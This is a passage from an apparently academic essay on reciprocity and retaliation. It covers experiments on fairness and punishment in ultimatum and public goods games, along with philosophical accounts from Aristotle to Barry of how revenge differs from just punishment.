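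Matthew Rabin published a rival model in 1993, in which players care about what the other person meant to do. He scores a player's kindness by taking what she gives, subtracting the midpoint of what she could have given, and dividing by the range. Suppose Adam expects Eve to accept whatever he offers, and he can offer her either 5 or 2. The midpoint is 3.5 and the range is 3, so offering 2 scores (2 − 3.5)/3 = −1/2, which is unkind. If he can offer only 2 or 0, the midpoint is 1 and the range is 2, so the same offer scores +1/2, which is kind. If he has no choice, it scores 0.

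Rabin then adds a term to each player's money, equal to the other player's kindness score multiplied by one plus the player's own. When Adam's score is positive, Eve gains by being kind to him, and when it is negative, she gains by being unkind. Fehr and Schmidt object that this adds dollars to a score that has no units. Suppose Adam offers 2 dollars when he could have offered 5. If Eve accepts, her own kindness score is 0 and the deal is worth 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 to her. If she refuses, her score is −1, the extra term is zero and she gets 0, so she accepts. But if the same money is counted in units of ten dollars, accepting is worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so she refuses. The model also allows too many equilibria, since two players who expect hostility from each other will both be hostile. Later models repair some of these faults, and Rabin's central claim, that the same 2 dollars can be an insult or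 a favour, is fairly easy to test.

### The same offer with different alternatives

In *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher had proposers choose between an 8/2 split and one alternative. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the alternative should not affect the responder's decision, because accepting 8/2 is always worth 2 − 6α. But about 44 percent of responders refused 8/2 when the alternative was 5/5, compared with 18 percent when the alternative was also 8/2 and 9 percent when it was for the proposer to keep all 10.

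The 18 percent who refused can't have been punishing anyone's choice, so inequality must matter to some people. The rise to 44 percent shows that many more refuse when the proposer could have offered an equal split but didn't. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the four games with 50 Australian psychology students. They then gave the same games to 45 others but told them a coin flip would decide the offer.

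| What the proposer could have offered instead of 8/2 | Refused 8/2 when told the proposer chose | Refused 8/2 when told a coin decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5/5 | 60% | 37% |
| 2/8 | 42% | 33% |
| Nothing else | 14% | 22% |
| 10/0 | 18% | 15% |

The coin matters because Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels could explain the earlier result without intentions. They suggested that people regard the most equal split *available* as fair, so 8/2 is fair beside 10/0 and unfair beside 5/5, whoever or whatever picks it. The right-hand column gives this idea some support, since refusals still varied with the alternative when nobody was to blame. But the gap between the 5/5 and 10/0 games shrank from 42 points to 22, which suggests that blame accounts for roughly half of the original gap. The samples were small, and with the coin the variation across all four games fell just short of statistical significance.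 The proposers were also simulated, though the students didn't know this.

In 1995 Sally Blount used a random device to set offers in the ordinary ultimatum game. Responders were willing to accept considerably less from the device than from a person, as Rabin would expect. But when a neutral third party set the offer, they demanded about as much as when the proposer set it, even though the proposer was no more to blame for the third party's offers than for the random ones. Fehr and Schmidt think Blount's procedure may have affected the results. In some treatments subjects decided as both proposer and responder before learning which role would count, and in one there were no real proposers.

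In *Testing theories of fairness*, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) designed a cleaner test. Two players, A and B, each began with 12 points. A could give B up to 6 points, which the experimenter tripled, or take up to 6 from B. B could then send points back, or give up points to destroy three times as many of A's. In one version A chose the move, and in the other an experimenter rolled two ten-sided dice in front of B to decide it, with odds that matched people's choices in an earlier experiment. Every B knew these odds, so B's in both versions had the same idea of what a normal move was.

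When dice determined A's move, B players rewarded and punished much less strongly, and 30 percent of them behaved entirely selfishly, while none did when A chose. On average, B players still responded a little to moves set by the dice. Falk and colleagues conclude that a model fails unless it includes both intentions and outcomes.

Experimenters can also separate the motives by changing what a refusal does. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, refusing an 8/2 offer took 2 from each player, leaving 6 and 0. The responder lost the 2 and was still 6 behind, so a person who only disliked inequality had no reason to refuse. Nineteen percent refused anyway, compared with 56 percent when refusal left both with nothing. So about a third of the usual refusals could come from a wish to hurt the proposer even when doing so doesn't narrow the gap.

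In Nicklisch and Wolff's *On the Nature of Reciprocity* (2011), a responder who turned down part of 12 euros kept a fixed fraction of the offer, either a half or a quarter depending on the treatment, and could then set the proposer's payment at any level at no extra cost. A responder who wants equality should leave the proposer with exactly what she has. Most models of retaliation predict that she leaves him with nothing after any unkind offer, since harsher punishment costs her no more. About 16 or 17 percent of responders fitted the first prediction and between 18 and 38 percent the second. But between 27 and 47 percent graded their punishment, leaving the proposer less the worse his offer was, which neither kind of model predicts. When refusing cost more, about a fifth of responders switched from graded punishment to leaving him nothing.

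Many people who retaliate also hold back. They seem to have a sense of how much retaliation a slight deserves, though that sense shifts when the slight has harmed them more.

### Whose unfairness people mind

In both models, a responder cares about her own position, either how her money compares with other people's or how kindly they have treated her. If she cared about fairness as a rule that applies to everyone alike, she would also object when somebody else got too little. Güth and Eric van Damme tested this by adding a third player, who had no say. The proposer divided the money three ways, and the responder accepted or refused on behalf of all three. Proposers gave the third player almost nothing, and responders seemed not to mind.

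People were no fairer when they voted. In another experiment, one of five players proposed a division that needed three votes to pass. Sixty-five percent of the proposals left two players with nothing, and most of these passed. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that people in bargaining games demand fairness mainly for themselves.

The same people may behave differently when they aren't bargaining. In one dictator game, the dictator got 12 whatever he chose, and could give the other two players 11 and 2, 8 and 3, or 5 and 4. More than half of the dictators chose 5 and 4, which is best for the worst-off player but has the smallest total, and 27 percent chose 11 and 2. The majority showed concern for the worst-off player when it cost them nothing and nobody was competing, which put them close to the position of an impartial judge.

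Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005), in *Fairness in bargaining*, found a less attractive side of this behavior. In some of their games the proposer divided $10 between the responder and a third person, keeping nothing for himself. If the responder refused, she and the third person got nothing, while the proposer got $0, $5 or $10, depending on the game. In other games the proposer divided the money between himself and the responder, and if the responder refused, the third person got the payment.

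A model based only on outcomes predicts the same number of refusals either way, because the responder faces the same sets of payoffs. But responders refused low offers more often when the payment would go to the third person than when it would reward the proposer, which looks like retaliation. Some responders still refused when the proposer would get nothing either way, even though refusing could hurt only the third person, who had done nothing. Intentions can't explain those refusals. Refusing 2 because a bystander would get 8 is closer to envy than to any principle of fairness.

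### Punishing free riders

In a public goods game, a person who takes advantage hurts a whole group, rather than one other player as in the ultimatum game. In Fehr and Gächter's version, four people get 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. A contributor therefore gets back only 0.4 of each token, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. If all four keep their tokens, each ends up with 20. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one player keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

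Fehr and Gächter then showed players what the others had contributed and let them pay one token to remove three from another player's income. To wipe out Ben's gain, the others must remove 12 of his tokens, at a total cost of 4. Each would rather someone else paid. If everyone were selfish, nobody would punish, so the threat of punishment wouldn't change contributions.

People did punish, and the less someone contributed compared with the rest of the group, the more they lost. The pattern was almost the same whether the same four people played ten rounds together or the experimenters reshuffled 24 people over six rounds so that nobody met anyone twice. In the second case, the punishers could not benefit later from changing someone's behavior. In questionnaires, they described resentment and an impulse to punish. Punishment raised contributions a great deal, even among the selfish players,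 who now had a reason to pay in.

In a 2008 study, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with about 1,100 students in 16 cities. People in every city punished low contributors, but in some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, they also punished people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher. The researchers called this antisocial punishment. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston to about 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people disapproved less of things like dodging taxes or fares.

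Some punishment of generous players may be revenge. A low contributor who suspects that they punished him in the last round can punish them in return, even if he doesn't know which of them did it. Others may dislike people who make them look mean. Either way, giving people the power to retaliate doesn't ensure that they will use it against those who broke the rule.

Also in 2008, Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage to each round in which punished players could take tokens from their punishers. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

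Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, studied why people retaliate. They ran a public goods game with 336 students in York, some playing alone and some in teams of three who had to discuss each move in a chat window. Most of the original punishment fell on players who had contributed less than their group's average. But players who punished these low contributors lost about as much to counter-punishment as players who punished good contributors. As under tit for tat, retaliation depended little on who had broken the rule first. According to the chat logs, people punished mostly because low contributions annoyed them, and retaliated mostly because being punished annoyed them. Punishment didn't significantly raise contributions among individuals or teams.

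So whether punishment leaves a group richer depends on the setting. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out how. Most experimenters change one feature of the game and hold the rest fixed, but this study varied 14 at once, including group size, the number of rounds, the cost of punishing and whether players could talk. It covered 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people.

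On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had, but it lowered earnings once the costs of punishing and being punished were counted. On a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything, groups without punishment scored 0.71 and groups with it scored 0.63. In a second set of experiments, with more groups for each version, the drop was smaller, from 0.72 to 0.68.

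Results varied widely around these averages. Under some conditions punishment raised the score from 0.56 to 0.80, and under others it lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.44. The best predictor of its effect was whether players could communicate, followed by whether their money started in the common fund or in their own pockets, whether they could contribute part of it or had to choose all or nothing, and how many rounds they played. These features also interact. For example, how much a longer game makes punishment more effective depends on whether players can communicate.

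The early finding that punishment makes groups cooperate has held up, but the further conclusion that it makes them better off holds only in some settings. People also punished in settings where it did not make the group better off, so they were probably not doing it mainly to make the group richer.

### Revenge or equality

Public goods games can't easily show why players punish free riders. Ben's free riding costs the others money and puts him 20 tokens ahead of them. Paying 1 token to take 3 from him hurts him and narrows the gap by 2, so a vengeful player and one who only dislikes inequality would both do it.

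In 2012 Nichola Raihani and Katherine McAuliffe used an online game to test whether people punish out of revenge or a dislike of inequality. One player could take a fixed amount from another, who could then pay to reduce the thief's money. The players' starting sums varied, so that after the theft the thief could be poorer than the victim, equally well off or richer. If victims wanted revenge, they should have punished in all three cases. But theft led to more punishment only when it left the thief richer. Raihani and McAuliffe concluded that inequality was the motive, and that there was no evidence of a desire to return the harm.

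Nine years later Paul Deutchman, working with both of them and another colleague, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. People were much more willing to punish someone who had stolen from them, and having less than the thief made them only slightly more willing. The title of their paper says that revenge motivates punishment "strongly" and inequity aversion "weakly".

The later finding deserves more weight because two of the researchers were revising their own earlier view, and because it agrees better with the ultimatum experiments. Güney and Newell's students refused the 8/2 split most often when they thought someone had passed over an equal one, and Falk and colleagues' players reacted far more strongly to a person's choice than to a roll of dice. If inequality explained nearly all of these reactions, neither change should have made much difference. But all three lines of evidence leave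 some role for inequality. That role is probably larger when players are offered a share than when they are robbed, because a theft draws their attention to the wrong rather than to the shares.

Children seem to learn to return harm before they learn to return favours. In a 2019 study by Nadia Chernyak and colleagues, children between about four and eight played games in which another player gave them something or took something away. The younger children took from players who had taken from them, but they were no more likely to give to players who had given to them than to anyone else. Only the older children reliably returned favours.

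This fits what adults do. Fehr and Gächter report growing agreement that people are readier to punish harm than to reward kindness. It is also less clear that intentions matter for rewards than for punishment. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt describe, people rewarded a player who was forced to make a neutral move at least as much as one who chose to be generous. In another, two thirds of players returned a kind move when the other player had chosen it, but only one third did when it was forced. The tendencies to reward and to punish are partly separate. In the game with the dice, when A decided for himself, 40 percent of B's both rewarded and punished, 21 percent only rewarded and 15 percent only punished.

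The children may have behaved this way partly because retaliating takes little more than anger, while returning a favour means giving something up for someone who can no longer take the favour back. Children may have to be taught to return favours. If so, following Gouldner's norm of returning benefits doesn't come easily, but the ease of retaliation is no reason to think retaliation is a better guide.

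### Doubts about the laboratory

Economists who accept these results at face value often speak of *strong reciprocity*, a willingness to give something up to reward or punish others with no prospect of a later return. *Weak* reciprocity is the self-interested kind that Hume's farmers needed. Critics of strong reciprocity have three main objections.

Some say that the subjects act as if they might meet again, following instincts that suited small ancestral groups. On this view, a person who refuses a low offer is protecting their reputation, even though nobody will hear about the refusal.

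Güney and Newell tried to test this by having 96 responders play two rounds with one partner and two with another, with every player's decisions made known to the next partner. If people refuse low offers to look tough, refusals should rise in this game. When the proposer could have offered 5/5, responders refused 52 percent of 8/2 offers, no higher than the 60 percent in the one-shot game. Refusals of 8/2 rose only when the proposer had no alternative, from 14 to 49 percent, and mostly in the first round with a new partner. Güney and Newell infer that resentment of unfair treatment drives most refusals and that reputation matters when there is nobody to resent. But the first result could also mean that people already treat a one-shot game as repeated, in which case actually repeating it should change little.

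Fehr and Gächter's results are a harder problem for this objection, because players who were told they would never meet again punished as much as players who stayed together. The critic has to suppose that being told this made no difference, even though people in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas do respond to the chance of another round.

Maxwell Burton-Chellew and his colleagues argue instead that many subjects misunderstand the game. In one experiment, people contributed about as much when they didn't know they were in a group as when they did. In another, people who knew they were playing with computers matched the computers' contributions, though a computer can't benefit from kindness or deserve a return. If such players are common, contributions that look like generosity or positive reciprocity may come partly from confusion about how to earn the most.

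This is a serious problem for public goods games, where working out the best selfish move takes some arithmetic, but a much weaker objection to the ultimatum game. Fehr and Schmidt stress that the selfish choice is obvious in such simple games; a responder only has to see that 2 is more than 0. Confusion also can't easily explain why people refuse an offer of 2 more often when the proposer could have offered 5. The evidence for retaliation is therefore stronger than the evidence for generosity.

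The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that although people will pay to punish in a laboratory, the experiments don't show how communities outside it keep people cooperating. In the ethnographic accounts he reviewed, members of small societies rarely sacrifice much individually to punish a free rider. They gossip about him, mock him or avoid him, which takes little sacrifice, and when they do something harsher they usually act together, with the group's approval.

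Some who replied to Guala said that experimenters use the laboratory to isolate a motive, as a physicist uses a vacuum, and never meant it as a model of village life. On that view, the experiments can still support claims about motives, but they don't show that lone, costly punishment explains human cooperation. Another reply is that gossip and avoidance also have drawbacks for the people who use them, since avoiding a neighbour means losing his help, so somebody still has to be angry enough to do it.

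Guala's point explains why the experiments with counter-punishment go so badly. A player who punishes alone has only her own opinion to support her, and her target may disagree. In a village, people would normally have discussed his behaviour before anyone punished him.

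## What separates retaliation from just punishment

In Kamei and Tabero's public goods games, players mostly punished low contributors out of annoyance, and the punished players mostly retaliated for the same reason. If the punishment was more justified than the retaliation, the difference must lie in something other than the players' feelings. Philosophers have looked for that difference since ancient Athens, and most of their answers concern how much harm a wrongdoer should suffer and who should decide.

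### Return in kind in the ancient world

The Pythagoreans held that justice is reciprocity, so a wrongdoer should suffer what he did. Aristotle rejects this in Book 5 of his *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thinks that someone struck by an officer should not strike back, and that someone who strikes an officer deserves more than a single blow in return. Modern readers may not share this deference to rank, but his other objection doesn't depend on it. Returning like for like ignores the great difference between voluntary and involuntary harm. Tit for tat has the same fault, since Ben responds to Anna's broken axle exactly as he would to a deliberate refusal.

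Aristotle still thinks reciprocity holds a city together. People who can't return evil for evil feel like slaves, and people who get no good for the good they give stop trading. But the return has to be proportionate. In his example a house is worth five minae, a Greek unit of money, and a bed is worth one, so a fair trade is five beds for a house rather than one. Traders therefore need a common measure, and Aristotle adds that they must settle the proportion while each still has his own goods. Someone who has already been injured can no longer do that, which is a good reason for a community to fix its penalties in advance.

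The eye-for-an-eye rule, or *lex talionis* (the law of retaliation), looks like such a penalty. It appears in Exodus and Leviticus, and earlier in the laws of the Babylonian king Hammurabi. One can read it as a demand that whoever blinds a man must lose an eye, or as a limit, so that he loses an eye and no more. The limit would rule out vengeance like that of Lamech, a descendant of Cain in Genesis, who boasts to his wives that he has killed a man for wounding him, and that if vengeance for Cain is sevenfold, vengeance for Lamech will be seventy-sevenfold. Some biblical scholars warn against taking the rule literally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014).

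A fixed penalty can still be unfair if it depends on who the victim was. Under Hammurabi's laws, a man of high status lost an eye for destroying an equal's eye, but paid a mina of silver for destroying a commoner's. Leviticus also demands an eye for an eye, but it then requires the same law for the stranger and the native-born. That requirement does more to make the rule fair than matching the injuries does.

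*Negative retributivism* is a modern philosophical version of the limiting reading. Its supporters think that a wrongdoer loses the right not to suffer proportionate punishment, but that there must be some other reason to punish him, such as deterring others. Positive retributivists think that giving wrongdoers the punishment they deserve is good in itself.

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates rejects returning harm altogether. He is in prison awaiting execution, after a verdict that he and his friend Crito both think unjust, and Crito offers to pay for an escape. Socrates answers that we must never do wrong, and that injuring someone is doing wrong, so we must not injure even a person who has injured us. He concludes that "neither injury nor retaliation nor warding off evil by evil is ever right", though he expects few people ever to believe this. He therefore refuses to escape, because escaping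 would injure the laws of Athens, and he doesn't think the city's having injured him first excuses that.

The doubtful step is that every injury is a wrong. Without qualification, that claim would seem to condemn punishment too, yet Socrates accepts that citizens should endure the city's prisons and whippings in silence. Plato suggests a way out in the *Republic*, where Socrates argues that injuring horses makes them worse as horses, and injuring people makes them worse in the virtue proper to people. If "injure" means making someone worse in that sense, a punishment can hurt people without injuring them, though real punishments may still make people worse.

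Socrates also relies on reciprocity more than his conclusion suggests. He imagines the laws reminding him that they gave him his birth, upbringing and education, and that by living in Athens for seventy years he agreed to obey them. Much of his case for accepting the sentence rests on a debt for benefits received, so he insists on returning good for good while refusing to return harm for harm. The laws add, in an argument that would excuse a good deal of tyranny, that he is no more their equal than a son is his father's or a slave his master's, and so may not do to them what they do to him.

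### Resentment corrected by sympathy

Some later philosophers asked how the wish to hit back would have to change to deserve respect. Adam Smith held in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a person deserves punishment if he is the proper object of resentment, and that resentment is proper when every impartial spectator, a bystander with no stake in the matter, would share it.

This corrects ordinary resentment in two ways. First, sufferers usually feel more than bystanders do, so a sufferer must lower his anger to the level of the spectator's indignation. Second, Smith thinks we can't share a man's resentment of the person who harmed him unless we also disapprove of that person's motives. The second correction meets Aristotle's objection, because a bystander who knew about Anna's axle would not share Ben's resentment.

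AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Resentment* explains that Smith gave resentment a proper place in morality and used the word to include indignation at wrongs done to other people. Smith also observed that satisfying resentment tends to correct the criminal and set an example to the public without anyone having to plan this. His theory fits crimes with victims best. Smith discussed a sentry executed under military law for falling asleep on watch. He thought the safety of the army may require the execution, but that a bystander has to make an effort to approve of it, which he would not need to do for a murderer's execution.

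John Stuart Mill gave a similar account in the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought that the desire to retaliate is natural and shared with animals, but that humans can also sympathise with people in general and understand that an attack on one person threatens others. For Mill, the natural feeling "has nothing moral in it", and what is moral is its subordination to "the social sympathies". A just person resents an injury to a stranger, and resents an injury to himself only if society has an interest in preventing injuries of that kind. Smith's test is whether an impartial bystander would share the feeling, while Mill's is whether acting on it serves the general good.

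Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, doubts that much resentment would survive being subordinated to the general good, as Mill proposes. If judgements about the general good determine when to resent, the feeling serves no purpose, and somebody who can subordinate it so firmly hardly feels resentment at all. Rosebury also thinks Mill describes the original feeling too broadly, because people feel vengeful only about what they take to be injuries, not about everything disagreeable that others do. This narrower description makes it harder to rule out a vengefulness that is justified but indifferent to the common good.

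In *The Origin and Development of the Moral Ideas* (1906), the Finnish philosopher and anthropologist Edvard Westermarck tried systematically to build morality out of retaliation. He classed both anger at an injury and gratitude for a kindness as retributive emotions, and held that moral disapproval and approval are versions of them. Disapproval differs from ordinary anger in being disinterested, general and at least apparently impartial. If Ben cheats Anna, her anger at him is moral disapproval if she would be just as angry had he cheated Carl, or had Carl cheated him. Westermarck included "apparently" because people can sincerely believe they are impartial when they are not. He was also a relativist, who thought that moral judgements express emotions and are not objectively true. His account is meant to explain what moral anger is, and does not show that the anger is correct.

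With these additions, the response is no longer retaliation. If Dora refuses to help Ben because he cheated Carl, she has no injury of her own to return. But she is still answering harm with harm, and her lack of a personal stake doesn't prove that harm is the right response. A whole village may condemn a man for staying out of a feud, including people who gain nothing by it and would condemn anyone else who did the same. Smith could reply that the villagers are not impartial spectators, because someone without local prejudice would not share their anger. That seems right, but then we need to know what impartiality requires before we can tell which resentments to trust.

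### Revenge and retribution

The American philosopher Robert Nozick listed five differences between revenge and retribution in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981).

| | Revenge | Retribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it responds to | Any injury or slight, even one that was not a wrong | Only a wrong |
| Amount | Need have no limit | Limited by the seriousness of the wrong |
| Tie to the victim | Personal ("because of what you did to my father") | None needed |
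| Feeling | Pleasure in another's suffering | None, or pleasure that justice is done |
| Other cases | Need not respond to similar acts | Commits the punisher to general principles |

Critics have attacked most rows of this table. Rosebury disputes the one about feeling, because a mother who kills her child's murderer may take no pleasure in his suffering and want only that he no longer exist. Philosophers also disagree about whether revenge must respond to a perceived wrong. Charles Barton, who defends revenge, thinks it always involves a judgement that the other person did wrong, while Suzanne Uniacke defines it as payback for an injury, whether or not the injury was wrongful. *The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* rejects the whole contrast as ideological, a way of making retribution look enlightened and revenge primitive. *Nozick's Revenge* points out that Nozick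 himself, unlike most retributivists, stressed the analogy between revenge and retribution.

The list works better as a set of standards than as a description of how avengers feel. Whether an avenger enjoys burning down a man's house matters much less to the man than whether there is a limit to what he will lose, and whether anyone else who did what he did would lose as much. Ben failed to treat like cases alike when he penalised only Anna, although his cousin Carl had also failed to return his help.

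However, a private person can sometimes meet these standards. Rosebury imagines that Dave punches him for no good reason, and that he punches Dave back equally hard. Dave can't reasonably complain, because he would have to appeal to a rule he has just broken. So the second punch is just, at least in the minimal sense that it does Dave no injustice. Yet nearly all the philosophers Rosebury surveys think private revenge is wrong. One explanation is that it is wrong to hurt anybody without achieving some greater good, but a retributivist who thinks deserved suffering is good in itself can't easily accept that. The other is that the victim is the wrong person to inflict the suffering.

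In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant made equality the measure of punishment: whatever undeserved evil you inflict on someone else, you inflict on yourself. A thief makes all property insecure, so he loses security in his own, and a murderer must die. Kant thought that even a community about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. But he held that a court must determine the punishment, not "your private judgement". The lecture notes *A Kantian View of Punishment* describe equality as a principle for civil authorities, not feuding families, and the philosopher Benjamin Vilhauer finds that Kant applied a different measure to wrongdoing in private relations.

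Kant also did not think a court should always copy the crime. A fine would hardly trouble a rich man who insults someone of lower rank, so Kant suggested that the court make him apologise in public and kiss the other man's hand, which would hurt his pride about as much as he had hurt his victim's. Someone has to judge whether the two humiliations are equal, and the insulted man is unlikely to be the best person to do it.

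A person can also deserve something without anyone having the right to impose it. The legal philosopher David Dolinko imagines a father who leaves almost everything to a bad son and very little to a good one. The good son might deserve half the estate, but nobody has the right to take it from his brother and give it to him. Similarly, Dave may deserve a punch without Rosebury having the right to deliver it. A retributivist can answer that Dave gave up his right not to be hit when he hit someone else, but this doesn't settle who may now hit him. John Locke thought that individuals without a state could punish offenders, as far as calm reason and conscience allowed, and that they transferred this right to the state when they formed one. The philosopher Antony Duff thinks only the state may punish crimes, because it speaks for the whole community. Other philosophers think anyone may in principle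 punish a person who has forfeited the right not to be punished, and they see the ban on vigilantes as a matter of political morality.

### Why victims return too much

Whoever has the right to punish in principle, there are practical reasons not to let victims decide how severe the punishment should be. In 2003 the neuroscientist Sukhwinder Shergill and three colleagues had pairs of people take turns pressing on each other's fingers. They told each person to press with the same force he had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38 percent each turn. At that rate, after eight turns it would be about thirteen times what it was at the start.

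Shergill and his colleagues found that people who tried to match a push with their own finger pressed too hard, even though they had no grudge and were trying to be exact. The researchers attributed this to the way the brain discounts sensations that a person's own movements produce, which makes the person's own push feel weaker than it is. People were much more accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick. Whether insults and injuries follow the same pattern is a conjecture, because a finger press is very different from either. But if each side of a quarrel even slightly underestimates the harm it does, both can sincerely believe that they are only getting even while the damage grows.

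People in a feud may also have reasons to exceed the limit on purpose. *Honor and Violence* (John Thrasher and Toby Handfield, 2018) explains feuds, duels and honour killings as costly signals, which outsiders believe because they are hard to fake. Where no government deters attackers, a family that answers small insults at great risk to itself shows that it is dangerous to provoke. On this reasoning, a measured response may be a poor signal, since a much weaker family could do the same. Thrasher and Handfield argue that such norms can leave everybody better off than they would be without a signal. They also think a society can become stuck with these norms, so that people keep sending the signal after it has stopped being informative.

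Thrasher and Handfield distinguish revenge from what they call purification, in which a group uses violence against its own members to assure outsiders that it keeps its commitments. Honour killing is a form of purification. The woman killed by her relatives has usually injured nobody, so even the strictest reading of an eye for an eye would not justify her death.

Private revenge doesn't always lead to a feud, and its defenders point out that it often ends the matter. But a court has advantages over even a restrained avenger, because the judge was not the person wronged, has no reputation for toughness to protect, and can consult a scale of penalties set before the quarrel.

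### When the enemy breaks the rules

Wars usually have no court with the power to stop either side, and armies have long enforced the rules by retaliating. A *belligerent reprisal* is a normally unlawful act that one side commits to make the other return to the rules. This purpose distinguishes it from revenge. It must also be proportionate, come after other measures have failed and end when the enemy complies.

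Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits reprisal attacks on civilians, and one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. Most treaty obligations, by contrast, are conditional on the other side's conduct. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may suspend a treaty that another party has seriously breached, but the convention makes an exception for humanitarian provisions that protect people.

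Reprisals against civilians differ from just punishment mainly because they harm people who did not commit the breach. Some have attributed the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War partly to revenge for German raids on Britain. Rosebury notes that, with rare exceptions, the inhabitants of Hamburg and Dresden had neither taken part in those raids nor authorised them in any real sense. Equal deaths on each side would look like an eye for an eye only to someone who thought of each country as a single person.

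Some governments do not fully accept the prohibition. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to respond to serious and deliberate enemy attacks on its civilians with measures that the Protocol otherwise forbids, solely to make the enemy stop, and only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. Italy, Germany and Egypt made statements that also left room for a response. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, and its objections include the restrictions on reprisals. In its 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross found it difficult to conclude that a ban on reprisals against civilians during fighting yet bound all states.

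These governments are making the argument for tit for tat: an enemy who knows you will keep the rules whatever he does has less reason to keep them himself. The argument is serious because the civilians whom a threat of reprisal might save are as innocent as those it endangers. But wars are full of misdirected bombs and false reports, so a government that orders a reprisal will often be responding to what its enemy regards as a reprisal. Even where the threat would work, carrying it out means killing people to influence someone else.

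Becker's rule in *Reciprocity* (1986) is that we should resist evil without doing evil in return. Resistance can hurt the wrongdoer a good deal, since it may include fighting him off or refusing to deal with him. A general who bombs a town to make the enemy stop bombing can also call this resistance, but the rule forbids the bombing because it does evil in the process.

Becker's distinction is harder to apply to the farmers. If Anna refuses to help Ben so that he can't cheat her again, she is resisting him. If she refuses so that he loses a harvest as she did, she is retaliating. The two refusals look identical and have the same payoffs. One can tell them apart by whether she still refuses once Ben has made amends and she is sure that he will repay her help, since someone who was only resisting would then have no reason to refuse. Hobbes applied a similar test when he condemned revenge that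 aims at no future good as "glorying in the hurt of another, tending to no end".

Many people think this leaves out something that wrongdoers deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rapist awaiting sentence whom illness has made harmless since his crime. He could live on a tropical island and occasionally be filmed in a prison, so that the public believes he is serving a hard sentence. The films would deter others, and he poses no threat that needs resisting. Most people still feel that he should suffer more, and it is fair to ask them why.

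### Punishment as fair play

In *Persons and Punishment* (1968), the philosopher Herbert Morris argued that a criminal owes a debt. Everyone benefits from other people's restraint and has to accept the same restraint in return. A criminal enjoys the benefits while refusing the burden, which gives him an advantage over people who kept the rules. Punishment takes that advantage away by "exacting the debt".

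Morris's theory has several attractions. It explains why the man on the island still owes something when he is no longer dangerous, and it limits punishment to the size of the advantage the offender gained. It also gives a reason why the community, rather than the victim, should punish, since the offender is in debt to everybody who kept the rules. It even makes punishment a matter of returning good for good, because the offender has failed to reciprocate other people's restraint.

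The theory suits free riding best. When Ben keeps all his tokens in Fehr and Gächter's game while the other three contribute everything, his advantage is clear, but there are two ways to measure it. Taking 12 tokens from him would cancel what he gained by not contributing, and taking 20 would bring him level with the others.

Murder is much harder to describe in this way, and the main objection to Morris is that he misidentifies what makes it wrong. A murderer deserves punishment because of what he did to his victim, and his unfairness to law-abiding people is at most a minor part of the reason. Measuring a crime's seriousness by the advantage the criminal gains also gives the wrong results. If a man who kills in a moment of anger over a minor offence gains only the freedom to express anger violently, he has gained little that others gave up, because most people don't want that freedom. Someone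 who commits a large fraud may gain far more, though we normally think the killing is the worse crime.

Michael Davis proposed measuring an offender's advantage by the price a licence to commit the crime would fetch at auction. But a licence for undetectable fraud might well sell for more than a licence to kill in anger, and Russ Shafer-Landau thought the proposal as implausible as the problem it was meant to solve. Other defenders say that the offender does wrong by shirking a burden that makes everyone's security possible, whether or not he gains. This seems to imply that someone who has just arrived from a collapsed state, and has not yet benefited from her new country's security, could attack people there without deserving punishment. *Retributive Desert as Fair Play* (2015) argues that critics have not yet answered Morris's theory in its strongest form, and that the theory remains the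 most plausible explanation of why criminals deserve to suffer.

Morris also has to assume that the rules distribute benefits and burdens fairly. Eve breaks the established terms when she refuses to help Adam in the year when it is her turn to go without. Adam and the neighbours may call his response punishment, but she has taken no unfair advantage of anyone. So on Morris's theory, we cannot tell whether a punishment is just without first asking whether the terms the offender broke were fair.

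## Justice as mutual advantage, as reciprocity and as impartiality

Philosophers disagree about what makes the terms of a bargain like Adam and Eve's fair. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), the British political philosopher Brian Barry contrasted two answers. On the mutual advantage view, just rules are those that self-interested people would accept because each expects to do better under them than without rules. On the impartiality view, they are the rules that people could accept if they met as equals. Lister recounts that the American philosopher Allan Gibbard objected in 1991 that Barry had ignored a position between these two. Barry discussed this position, which he called justice as reciprocity, in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) and rejected it.

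Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, sets out the three questions that Barry asks of any theory of justice: what makes a set of rules just, what motive people have for behaving justly, and how the two answers fit together. Barry thinks a theory fails if the motive it proposes gives people no reason to keep the rules it counts as just.

### One harvest and three ways to share it

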